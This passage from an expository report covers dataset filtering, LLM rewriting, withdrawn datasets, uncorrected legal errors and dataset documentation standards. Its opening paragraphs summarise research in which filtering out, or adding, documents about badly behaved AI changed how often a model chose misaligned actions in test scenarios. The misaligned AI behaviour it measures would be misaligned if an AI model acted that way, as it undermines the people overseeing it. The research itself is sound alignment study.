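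The fall from 45% to 9% probably overstates the benefit, because the model had read thousands of documents about each scenario. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the improvement there was almost as large. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world, and the researchers could afford only one training run per condition. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI did better than the unfiltered model, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that bad examples make models behave badly. The model that had read good examples kept its advantage. When the prompt told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it scored 9% and the unfiltered model scored 34%. However, it lost about four percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

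In a change log, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Adding 1% changed the model's answers more than removing 9.3%. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples in a short final stage, less than a thousandth of all the training text, produced most of the effect. The total size of the corpus can also be misleading. Tice and colleagues replaced the documents they removed with repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered corpus still had 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique.

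### What filters remove by accident

Many developers filter out toxic or offensive text. Research on C4 in 2021 found that its filters removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven filters on samples of English web pages from Common Crawl. They looked up the people named on those pages in a database that gave their gender and origin, then counted how many mentions of them each filter removed.

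Women lost the most mentions under all five filters for harmful text. A word list used to make C4 produced the largest gap, removing 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The other four filters each removed less than 1% of any group's mentions. "Sex" was among the words that the C4 list matched most often, and the occupation most often removed among Western women was pornographic actor.

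Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters make vulnerable groups even less visible in training data. Their evidence supports this well for women but less well for people from formerly colonised countries, because the C4 list removed a smaller share of mentions of men from those countries than of Western men. The study also covers only people well known enough to be in the database, so it doesn't measure how filters affect ordinary people writing about their own lives.

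The losses also depend heavily on which filter the developer picks. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that another had flagged. Two general quality filters removed far more text than any of the harm filters, and removed more mentions of men than of women. The quality filter modelled on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged. A label such as "filtered for quality and safety" therefore gives readers little information about what was removed.

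Filtering also affects subjects other than people. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that common quality filters, at their usual settings, remove "substantial amounts of high-quality technical content". Beam's developers first sorted web pages by subject, then used separate filters for technical pages.

### Rewriting documents with a language model

Filtering leaves developers with less text. They can recover some of it by using a language model to rewrite messy web pages into cleaner versions. They could also rewrite documents to change the message. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers might "recontextualise" existing discussion of misaligned AI instead of deleting it.

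Training on rewritten text can improve a model. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compares models trained on the best tenth of raw web text with models also trained on the best tenth of the rewritten text. At 7 billion parameters, adding the rewritten text raised accuracy on a set of general-knowledge tests from 51.3% to 54.3%, and scores on a test of resistance to common falsehoods also improved. Some of that gain may come from more varied training text. A higher average score doesn't mean that each rewritten page is faithful to its source.

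*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) checks whether rewriting preserved the facts in a published corpus of medical web text. A language model compared 501 rewritten documents with their originals, and the researchers reviewed by hand every pair flagged for invented facts. Most of the flags were correct. When a source page had little content, the rewriting model sometimes made up a fluent clinical story. It also turned cautious statements into confident ones, and in one case it reversed a guideline on prescribing.

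Rewriting can also change whose voice a text is in. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) has models rewrite patients' accounts of their symptoms in the style of a clinical case. The paper is about medical question answering rather than training data, but the task is similar. In one set of rewrites, 34% gave the patient an age the account had not mentioned. The models seem to have added what a clinical case normally contains. The rate of invention ranged from 5% to 39% across models, so a record of a rewritten corpus should name the model that rewrote it.

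In an invented example, someone writes on a local forum, "My nan reckons the well made folk poorly, but the council says it's fine." A model might rewrite this as "Contaminated well water caused illness among residents." The new version states the grandmother's suspicion as fact, omits both her and the council as sources, and removes the dialect and any sign that people disagreed. The medical audit checked for invented facts, altered negation and changed clinical relations, so it was not designed to catch lost dialect or missing attribution.

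Counting documents can reveal a deletion but not a rewrite. Comparing the old and new text doesn't help much, because even a faithful rewrite changes nearly every sentence, so someone has to read both versions and decide whether the meaning has changed. That is impossible if the publisher didn't keep the originals or link them to the rewrites. Authors who search for their original wording may also fail to find their own work.

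### What developers disclose

EleutherAI observed in 2025 that some developers report filtering for safety, but none describe their methods, how much data they remove or how much the filter changes what the model can do. Chen and colleagues' report from Anthropic partly addresses this criticism by describing the classifiers and the filter's effect, but it omits the share of data removed and whether any released model uses the filter.

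Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had worsened over time. C4's makers released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can see what the filter removed. More recent reports tend to be vague. Google's Gemma report mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content, without further detail.

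*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of 41 model releases, found a similar pattern for data processing in general. Of the 27 releases where the developer shared the model but little of the data or code behind it, 14 adequately explained the purpose of the processing, 10 the methods and 6 the specific techniques. The other 14 releases were more open, and all of them adequately explained all three. Meta did so for Llama 1, adequately explained none of the three for Llama 2, and explained all three again for Llama 3.1. When a release doesn't describe its filtering, readers can't assume that the developer did none or that an earlier description still applies.

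*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model for which about 70% of the pretraining text came from public datasets released by Nvidia. The paper names those datasets and says the developers applied "additional filtering to some components". Someone who downloads the Nvidia data therefore has the source of most of the corpus, but not the exact text used to train the model.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, disclosed more than most when it announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced this to security material in the general data used in the middle of training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful attempts. It removed the material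 from both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model is still good at hacking.

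This comparison lets the public see what the filter achieved, which EleutherAI had found missing. But Maier notes that the announcement gives no information on the training data, so outsiders don't know how Moonshot identified the security material or how much it removed. It is also unclear at which stage of training the filtering began. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". If Moonshot started from the finished K3, the new model may have kept whatever K3 had learned from unfiltered data.

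### Should developers publish their filters?

The main safety argument for secrecy is that a good filter can also be used to find the material it removes. Someone could look up the terms on a blocklist for biological weapons, or run the classifier on an ordinary web crawl and keep the documents that a developer would discard. People who want their text in the training data could also word it to avoid a published blocklist. EleutherAI says it could be relatively open because its filter targeted a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, which suggests it would have published less about a filter for the dangerous knowledge itself.

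Developers often withhold more than this argument justifies. It supports keeping the term list, the classifier and the list of removed documents private when the topic is dangerous, but it gives little reason to hide the topic, the kind of method, the share of data removed or the effect on tests. For example, knowing that a company removed 4% of its corpus doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The argument is even weaker for filters aimed at offensive language or discussion of AI, because the removed text is mostly harmless and which words to filter is open to dispute. EleutherAI suggests competition and fear of copyright lawsuits as other motives for silence.

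Keeping the removals secret also achieves little if the developer publishes the filtered corpus and the source is public, because anyone can compare the two and recover what the filter removed. This is harmless and useful if the filter removed AI stories, but if it removed weapons research, the comparison would produce a list of that research. The developer then has a reason to keep the filtered corpus private as well.

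Outsiders need at least the general description to make sense of a model. Without it, they can't tell whether a model does badly on virology questions because it is weak at biology or because the developer removed the subject. Users need it too, because a filtered model can give fluent but entirely false answers, as some of Rathi and Radford's models did on medical questions. A warning that the developer had filtered out medicine would give users a reason to look elsewhere.

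People who reuse a filtered corpus need more detail about the filtering than people who use a model trained on it. For example, a hospital that wants to train a model for nurses should know that a weapons filter may have removed much of the text on infectious disease. The hospital needs an estimate of how many harmless medical documents the filter removed, but it doesn't need the blocklist. The developer can make this estimate by checking a sample of the removed documents by hand, and can publish only the counts.

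## How unrecorded changes reach later research

A developer who filters or rewrites a corpus knows what changed, but researchers who pick up the data two years later often don't. Some use a copy on another site, a derivative, or a larger collection that includes the data, rather than the developer's version. Others use a model that somebody else trained on it, or copy a published score without opening the files. An edit can reach later work by any of these routes with no record of the change. An old error can also reach later work after it has been corrected in the original, because the correction doesn't change the copies.

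### Routes from one dataset to many papers

The simplest route is direct reuse. Two research groups that download a dataset from the same address in different years can get different data, as users of the US health datasets could after the 2025 edits.

Errors in a dataset can also reach later research through datasets derived from it. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* counts at least 20 datasets that extend Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition. If the original is corrected, each of these datasets keeps the old errors until its maker rebuilds it.

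A mirror is a copy of a dataset's files on another site, often one the publisher doesn't control. In April 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about 10 million face images. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that somebody uploaded the set to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months later.

When a dataset is merged into a larger collection, users can overlook its documentation. EurlexResources, a dataset of European Union law, is part of a legal corpus called MultiLegalPile, and the research papers in peS2o are part of Dolma, a corpus for training language models. A developer who downloads Dolma does not need to visit the page for peS2o and could easily miss a warning there.

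Researchers also copy scores from earlier papers. They have to compare a new method with older ones, and copying an old result is quicker than running the old method again. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, the review of research on training classifiers when one class is rare, found six columns of results in one paper that exactly match another group's paper on all nine datasets the two papers share. The later paper says that it uses the same datasets but not that it copied the results. Two other papers, both from one group, print the same ratio of common to rare examples for the "vehicle" dataset, and no definition of the ratio produces that number from the class counts. Copying a score is harmless if the new experiments use the same files and set-up. If somebody edited the data in between, the comparison is invalid, and a reader who doesn't know about the copying has no reason to suspect a problem.

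Finally, unrecorded changes can reach later research through trained models. Many researchers take a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset, and adapt it to their own task. They can therefore depend heavily on a dataset without downloading any of it.

### How 30 labels can change a comparison

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, each with a label that gives the right answer, and the publisher silently changes 30 of the labels. An unchanged model gives the same answers as before, so its score can change only on those 30 items. If it matched *a* of the old labels and matches *b* of the new ones, its score moves by (*b* − *a*)/1,000. A model that scored 87% on the old labels could therefore fall to 84% if it matched all 30 old labels and none of the new ones, or rise to 90% in the opposite case.

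If the publisher corrected mistakes, a good model had probably disagreed with many of the old labels, so its score will rise. If the new labels are wrong, its score will probably fall.

The edit can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example every label is yes or no, so a model that missed an old label automatically matches the new one:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on the old test set | 870 | 860 |
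| Correct on the 30 items, old labels | 25 | 5 |
| Correct on the 30 items, new labels | 5 | 25 |
| Correct on the new test set | 850 | 880 |

Suppose model A scores one point higher than model B on a test set's old labels, but three points lower on the new ones. If one paper reports 87% for A on the old labels and a later paper reports 88% for B on the new ones, a reader will conclude that B is slightly better. But the two scores can't show which model is better, because they were measured against different labels. If both papers stated which version of the test set they used, the reader could at least see the problem.

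Error bars don't account for changed labels. For a score of 87% on 1,000 items, the usual margin of error is about two points either way, but it covers only the chance involved in which items were chosen for the test. If the 30 changed labels are in the training data, the score can shift by more than three points, because a retrained model can change its answer to any item.

### Familiar datasets with several versions

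The Iris dataset gives petal and sepal measurements for 150 flowers of three species, and researchers have used it for decades to try out classifiers. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) report in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* that, after years of use, people discovered several versions in wide circulation. In one, the 90th flower has a petal length of 5 instead of 4. In another, the 35th flower has the wrong petal width, and the 38th has the wrong sepal width and petal length, so the two flowers have identical measurements. Longjohn and colleagues conclude that the scores in a large number of published papers are "not necessarily comparable".

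They don't report how much the scores differ, but the effect is probably small. One wrong version changes one of the 600 measurements, and the other changes three. The 35th and 38th flowers belong to a species that is easy to tell from the other two, so a classifier will usually still get them right. The 90th is riskier, because the error lengthens its petal and makes it look more like a different species. Misclassifying one flower changes accuracy by two-thirds of a percentage point. That matters only when a paper claims to beat another method by one or two flowers, which can happen on a dataset where most methods do well.

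Iris has an original to check against, but in the SMOTE literature readers often can't tell what the original was. Besides the 195 dataset entries of unclear origin, there are the 347 that authors had modified themselves. For 109 of those, the paper leaves out information needed to repeat the change, such as which class the authors treated as rare. The review also found that of 192 datasets for which at least two papers give a size, 90 appear with more than one size. "Thyroid" has 7,200 rows in five papers and 720 in four, and "pima" has 768, 769, 635 or 590.

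Some of the 90 are subsamples that the authors declared, not silent edits. The names have also become confusing. One paper lists twenty test datasets, including a full set of satellite data and, under a different name, the training portion of the same set.

The reviewers used AI agents to extract the entries. A second, blind pass over a sample matched 84% of values, and the differences led to 13 corrections and 112 filled blanks, so the main counts are unlikely to be far off. The 76 papers are hand-picked influential work and don't represent every paper that uses SMOTE. Practice seems to be improving. Author-modified data made up 58% of entries before 2005 and 5% in 2025 and 2026, as more researchers used ready-made versions from public repositories.

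An exploratory test in the review suggests that authors don't modify data to make their own methods look good. New methods beat SMOTE in 75% of decided comparisons on modified or artificial data and in 80% on original data. Scores from different papers are still hard to compare, even when the changes were made in good faith.

### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

By the time anyone fixes a dataset, faulty copies are already in use, so the fix has to reach those copies too. The most extreme fix is to withdraw the whole dataset. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined what happened to two face and person datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, after their creators took them down in April 2019. Researchers had made DukeMTMC from video of people walking across Duke University's campus, in breach of the university's ethics rules. Critics had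 objected that the people in both datasets never consented and that companies tied to mass surveillance were using the images.

Peng and colleagues gathered papers that cited each dataset or one of its well-known derivatives, took a sample of about 20%, and read each paper to see which data it had used. In papers published in 2020, they found this:

| How the paper got the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
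| --- | --- | --- |
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Pre-trained model | 0 | 26 |
| Total uses in the sample | 73 | 54 |

That scales up to hundreds of uses in a single year across all the papers. Almost none of the DukeMTMC papers used the original dataset, which Duke's researchers had withdrawn. Sixty-three of the 73 used one derivative, a set of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras, which stayed online. Taking down the original therefore had little direct effect on how people used the data.

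The count doesn't prove that researchers ignored the withdrawal, because a 2020 paper may describe work that began before April 2019 or was already under review by then. But Peng and colleagues could not find every derivative, so they treat their totals as minimums.

Many users may not have known that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the university's student newspaper, but the dataset's website simply disappeared. Neither withdrawal came with a request to stop using the data. Microsoft had also restricted MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 code repositories that offered models trained on it repeated the restriction.

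Vague dataset references make it harder to tell which papers a change affects. Of 446 papers that used, or appeared to use, one of the datasets or a derivative, 42 didn't give enough information to identify which one. Seven reported using a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying whose, although several existed.

Luccioni and colleagues looked at six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down, and found that three had disappeared with no explanation on their websites. The creators of Tiny Images, by contrast, published a letter that explained the offensive labels in their dataset and asked people to delete their copies, but the dataset still circulates. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets based on Tiny Images, also remain in use, and nobody has systematically checked whether the reasons for the withdrawal apply to them.

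CIFAR also shows that researchers may not adopt a repair even when it is well documented. Researchers found that up to 10% of its test images had duplicates in the training images, so a model could score well by memorizing them. They replaced the duplicates and released the result under a new name, ciFAIR, but many researchers went on using the original. Longjohn and colleagues describe a similar case with German Credit, a set of bank records from 1994. Its documentation mixed up the codes for several variables, so a reader would mistake renters for homeowners. A researcher traced the original papers and published a corrected version in 2019, also under a new name, but the faulty version stayed in the repository.

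Releasing repaired data under a new name protects old results, because nobody can mistake it for the original. But people who search for the name they know will still find the faulty version by default. Researchers also have a reason to keep using that version, because scores on the repaired data would not be comparable with those in earlier papers. Some datasets have nobody to announce a fix. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out that developers abandon some test sets, and suggests that government agencies or industry groups keep lists of test sets that people should no longer use.

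### Official corrections that never arrive

The European Union corrects a mistake in a published law by issuing a corrigendum, a notice with the correct wording. The original text stays online unchanged, so a dataset maker who collects only the laws as first published will collect the mistakes without the corrections.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measures how often this happens. Gracia extracted corrections that apply to a single language version of a law, in French, Italian or English, and searched for the affected passages in EurlexResources. The search could tell the faulty wording from the corrected wording for 2,082 corrections, and the dataset contained the faulty wording for 1,989 of these (95.5%). Nobody had tampered with the data, and a rate near 100% is expected because Gracia found no corrigenda among the 337,204 documents checked.

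Many of the mistakes are serious. In a random sample of 100, 46 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and without it the number falls to 20. In the French text of a directive on the working time of road transport workers, the faulty version requires employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two.

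Gracia also compared a list of 38,422 retracted scientific papers with peS2o and estimated that peS2o contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of those, the corpus contains no mention of the retraction. Not all of these papers are wrong, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or because the same work was published twice. Only 27% of the retraction notices cite errors or unreliable results, though a notice can give several reasons.

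The faulty text was much rarer in general web data. Gracia confirmed copies of at least 124 of 1,764 EU-law errors in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual web corpus, and nearly all the copies were on sites the EU doesn't run. In a sample of the English corpus FineWeb, 60 of 2,321 known errors in internet technical standards appeared on pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. Under a stricter rule for dating the corrections, that number drops to 2.

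### Do models repeat the errors?

Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers depend on which version of a law one reads, and asked five language models to answer them without any documents. In 57% of the 295 answers, the model committed to neither version. When it did commit, it gave the faulty version 45% of the time (plausible range 31% to 60%), which is close to chance. Only one answer said that the model didn't know.

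A second test showed the models both passages and asked which one applies. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and marked one as the corrigendum, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, so the result is weak evidence of legal reasoning, but it suggests that the models had lacked information about which text was current and could use it once they had it. Gracia didn't test whether the same labels would help in training data.

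None of this shows that EurlexResources caused the wrong answers. To look for a connection, Gracia compared a language model trained on MultiLegalPile with the general model it was built from, checking which version of 1,602 passages each model assigned a higher probability. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would assign the faulty version a higher probability at least five percentage points more often than the general model. The legal model did so in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The models may have learned the errors from other sources, or may have been guessing.

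Gracia reports other weaknesses in the study. One AI model did all the readings and judgments, and the only human check was by a law student who reviewed the main legal examples and a few answers. The first version of the search rule for EU law failed its accuracy check, and the 95.5% comes from a revised rule that passed. Gracia didn't ask comparable questions about passages that nobody had corrected, so there is no ordinary error rate to compare with the 45%. The five models were ones that Gracia could run locally or through a French hosting company, and stronger models might do better. Gracia also co-founded the company that makes the measuring tool. The findings about models are more tentative than the finding that the corrections are missing. That finding is still solid because it follows from how the dataset was made, and anyone can check it against the published files.

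### An edit that barely mattered: blurred faces in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Only three of the 1,000 categories in its best-known part are kinds of people, but many photographs in other categories also show people, such as someone sitting in a chair or walking a dog. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used a face detector and paid workers to find 562,626 faces, in 17% of the images. They blurred the faces, then trained 15 kinds of neural network three times on the original images and three times on the blurred ones. They tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on.

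Blurring hundreds of thousands of faces reduced average accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points when the network's first guess had to be right, and by 0.4 points when any of its top five guesses could count. Networks trained on the blurred images were also about as good a starting point as those trained on the originals for four other tasks, including detecting people.

Accuracy changed much more in some categories than on average. When the networks had five guesses, accuracy fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 points for masks, because people hold or wear these objects over their faces. First-guess accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 points for Siberian huskies, although most of those photographs show no human face. The two breeds look so alike that a network's preference between them is close to arbitrary, and retraining on blurred images shifted that preference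 toward huskies. The difference disappeared when the networks had five guesses.

Even a difference of 0.7 points can mislead someone who compares results across versions. On the original images, ResNet101 scores 77.3% and ResNet152, a larger network of the same design, scores 77.9%. On the blurred images, ResNet152 scores 77.3%, so a reader who compared that figure with ResNet101's score on the original images would conclude that the extra size did not improve accuracy. Yang and colleagues avoided this mistake by testing every network on both versions. ImageNet's maintainers later adopted the blurring, so researchers who quote an ImageNet score now need to say which images they used.

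### What separates harmless edits from harmful ones

An edit does little damage if it doesn't affect what the study measures. Blurring a driver's face doesn't make the car harder to recognise, but blurring the face behind a harmonica does make the harmonica harder to recognise. Accuracy also fell further when more of the image was blurred. Top-five accuracy dropped by an average of 0.3 points in categories where blurring covered less than 1% of the image area, and by 4 points where it covered at least 8%.

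The same error can be harmless in one study and invalidate another. With German Credit, the wrong code table wouldn't change the accuracy of a classifier that treats the codes as arbitrary symbols, but a researcher who uses the data to ask whether home owners repay their loans would get the wrong answer. Longjohn and colleagues describe a similar problem with a dataset of blood tests and alcohol consumption. Its creators had added a column to split the rows into training and test sets, and the documentation didn't explain it clearly. Researchers in many highly cited papers mistook that column for the diagnosis and trained models to predict it, so their results were meaningless.

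Edits to test labels deserve more suspicion than edits to training data of the same size, because each changed label can directly change a score, while many other training examples can dilute the effect of a few bad ones. Those few can still matter to someone who needs a particular fact. A model with high average accuracy on EU law may still give an employer the wrong answer about how long to keep working-time records.

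Researchers have measured the spread of these changes much better than their consequences. Peng and colleagues counted papers that used withdrawn images but did not measure harm to the people pictured. Gracia suggested that a professional might rely on a wrong deadline, or that software might implement a faulty standard, but did not look for cases. The studies of Iris and SMOTE show that many published scores may not be comparable, but not how many conclusions would change if everyone had used the same files. Finding out would take little computing for small tables like Iris, because anyone with both versions can run the same methods on each. For a language model, the equivalent experiment requires training the model twice, once with the corrections and once without.

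## What documentation standards ask about changes

Edited datasets would cause less trouble if editors always recorded their changes in the same place and answered the same questions about them. Many groups have published forms for documenting datasets, and *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres et al., 2026) reviews 51 such proposals, most of them from 2022 to 2024. But the best-known forms mostly describe a dataset at release and include few questions about what changed afterwards.

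### Datasheets for Datasets

A datasheet is a list of standard questions about a dataset that its maker answers in prose. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), first circulated in 2018. The questions cover the reasons for making the dataset, its contents, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance, in that order.

Questions about edits appear mainly under preprocessing and maintenance. The preprocessing questions cover any cleaning or labelling, such as removing items. Dataset makers also state whether they saved the raw data and whether the cleaning software is available, with links to both. A reader can use those links to reconstruct an edit without relying on the maker's description.

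In the maintenance section of a datasheet, dataset makers link to any list of errors and explain who will update the dataset, how often, and how users will hear about updates. They also state whether older versions will stay available. If the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in a datasheet for its 2021 table, it would have had to explain how it would announce a change such as renaming the "gender" column.

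But most of these answers are plans written before any edit. No question covers what the latest update changed, so a publisher can promise to announce changes on a mailing list, never do so, and leave the datasheet as it was. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that documentation can cause harm if nobody updates it when the data changes, because people make decisions based on inaccurate information.

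The datasheet is also unclear about redaction. One question covers information missing from individual items. Its instructions exclude anything removed intentionally, but give redacted text as an example of what to include. A hospital that has masked patients' names could reasonably read this as requiring it to report the masking or as exempting it.

### Data Cards and Healthsheet

Google researchers Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson introduced Data Cards in 2022. Their template has a detailed section on transformations, such as redacting a field or filling in missing values. For each transformation, the publisher names the affected fields, describes the method and compares the data before and after. A separate section gives the current version number, the date of the last update and any planned changes. The template covers the method and size of an edit well, but a publisher can list every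 transformation without saying which version introduced it.

Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts and then adapted the datasheet for medical data in *Healthsheet*. The machine learning researchers and clinicians among them wanted to know what had changed between versions, why, and with what effect. One interviewee described going back and forth with data providers to find out whether "sex" meant sex at birth or how patients identified themselves. Users of the relabelled federal health tables have the same problem.

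Healthsheet has a set of questions about versions. The publisher states which version the form describes, how it differs from the others and why it exists. They also state whether the new version has more or fewer patients, and whether they removed any patients, fields or data points, and why. Of the forms compared here, Healthsheet is the closest to a change log, but a hospital can still answer that it "removed patients with incomplete records" without saying how many or defining "incomplete".

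### Formats that software can read

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, an industry group. A Croissant file is a machine-readable description of a dataset's files and columns, and it can include hashes of the files. The file also gives a three-part version number. Under the format's guidance, the publisher raises the first part when existing data changes, the second when data is only added, and the third when only the packaging changes. If version 1.4.0 becomes 2.0.0, users know that some of the old data has changed, but not which data or how.

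According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, Croissant's responsible AI extension requires detailed information about the people who labelled the data, their instructions and their devices. For edits, it has only free-text fields, such as one for preprocessing. Croissant 1.1 lets publishers use a W3C provenance vocabulary to link a dataset to its source and to the process that produced it. This helps with derivatives, but the link to the process is useful only if somebody has described that process.

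The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 to help businesses judge data they buy or share. Publishers record who issued a dataset, how the data originated and what uses the licence allows. They also link to the records of any source datasets and give the date of the previous version. A buyer can therefore trace a dataset back to its original sources, but the standards have no field for what changed at each step. The standards body OASIS has since taken up the work.

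In September 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an outline of a possible standard for documenting AI datasets and models, and invited comments. NIST meant the outline as a starting point for standards bodies, so the comparison below leaves it out.

### How the forms compare

This table shows what each form requires of someone who edits an existing dataset. "General" means the answer would fit under a broad heading such as preprocessing, but the form has no specific question about it.

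| | Datasheets | Data Cards | Healthsheet | Croissant 1.1 | Data Provenance Standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did you remove? | Yes, as an example of preprocessing | Redacted fields | Yes | General | No |
| What did you rewrite? | General | General | General | General | No |
| By what rule? | Link to the software | Method and software | General | General | No |
| How much? | No | Comparison of before and after | Only whether there are more or fewer patients | No | No |
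| Why? | No | Reason for choosing the method | Yes | No | No |
| From which parent version? | Link to the raw data | Any sources the publisher joined | Version described, and how it differs from others | Link to the source dataset | Links to sources, and date of previous version |

None of the five has a specific question about rewriting. Most of them date from before developers commonly used language models to rewrite whole corpora, which makes the gap understandable, but it is now serious because rewriting is among the hardest edits to detect afterwards. To cover all six points, a publisher could combine Healthsheet's questions about versions with the before-and-after comparison from Data Cards and add a question about rewriting.

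### A useful answer and an evasive one

A form with the right questions can still get poor answers. Suppose a publisher releases version 2.1 of RiverNews, an invented corpus of local news. Here are two ways to describe the same edit:

| Question | Evasive answer | Useful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent version | Public news data | RiverNews 2.0, with 1,200,000 articles |
| Removed | Harmful and low-quality content | 18,400 articles (1.5%) with graphic descriptions of violence |
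| Rewritten | Light cleaning | 52,000 articles (4.3%), to take out advertising inside the text |
| Rule | State-of-the-art classifiers | Removal: our violence classifier, version 1.3, for scores above 0.8. Rewriting: a named model, with the prompt included in the download |
| Known errors | Some noise may remain | Of 200 removed articles we read, 46 were ordinary court reports. Of 200 rewrites, 9 changed the meaning |
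| Reason | To improve quality and safety | Schools asked for a version suitable for pupils |

A researcher who studies crime reporting can estimate from the useful answer that the filter removed about 4,200 ordinary court reports, and would know to use version 2.0 instead. The evasive answer contains no hint of the problem, but it leaves no question blank, so anyone who checked only that the form was complete would accept both answers.

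Only the hand checks in the useful answer take much extra time. The script that made the edit already contains the parent version, the rule and the threshold, and it can count the affected articles.

### Edits that publishers don't think of as edits

Publishers can also leave a change out of the documentation because it happens before they think editing has begun. A program called an extractor turns web pages or PDFs into a text corpus by separating the text from everything else. In doing so, it keeps or drops the markup that shows a document's structure, such as headings and bullet points.

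According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), no dataset card (the page that describes a dataset to its users) for C4, The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb, DCLM or several other large corpora reports how much structural markup the text contains. The developers mostly chose their text extractors for speed or for the amount of good text they produced, and any change to the markup was a side effect.

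The filter used to build C4, for example, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. Headings rarely end that way, so the filter removed most of them, which can change what a page means. If a page lists old medical advice in full sentences under the heading "Withdrawn", the filter would drop the heading and keep the advice.

Corpora made from PDFs have much more markup, because newer extractors try to reproduce the layout of the page. Freeburg found structural markup in 4% of documents in C4, 21.5% in FineWeb and 74% in a PDF-derived part of Dolma 3. A second measurement of the Dolma 3 part gave 69%. A developer who switches between these corpora therefore changes the form of the training text as well as its subject matter, and the dataset cards contain no warning of this.

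Freeburg cites a study in which the choice of extractor changed the finished model's accuracy on questions about tables by up to ten percentage points. Freeburg's own experiments suggest that the presence of a heading matters more than how the text marks it. Language models predicted the next passage less well when the heading was missing, but changing the heading's notation made no measurable difference. These experiments used existing models, so they don't show how removing headings from the training data would affect a model.

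Some developers do record this step. Every record in FinePDFs, a corpus made from PDFs, has a field that names the extractor. In its report on Llama 3, Meta explains that it removed Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, because it harmed the model's performance. Freeburg proposes that every dataset card name the extractor, its version and settings, and its output format, and give a count of the remaining markup.

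Freeburg's own study shows why such records matter. The original run behind ten of the corpus measurements saved no output file, and for seven of them nobody recorded the sample size, corpus version or date. Freeburg could repeat six of the ten, but not the one for The Pile, because the available copy no longer includes Books3 and four other parts.

Freeburg also cites the review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues as finding that none of the tools it covers has fields for extraction. The review describes tools that record preparation steps and transformations, so a publisher could name the extractor there. But a general question about preprocessing doesn't prompt for extraction, so the publisher would have to think of it as a change worth recording.

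### How publishers use the forms

Many more researchers cite these forms than fill them in. When Healthsheet appeared in 2022, 574 works had cited *Datasheets for Datasets*, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues observed that only a few had produced a datasheet.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), the largest study of actual documentation, analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or popular datasets may have makers with more time and help. Even a complete card could omit every edit at the time, because Hugging Face's suggested sections did not include one for changes between versions.

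A smaller, more recent study, *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), looked at maintenance directly by checking the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face and three other sites. Publishers most often explained how to use the data. They documented very poorly how they had generated it and how it was maintained over time. Documentation for less popular datasets is probably worse.

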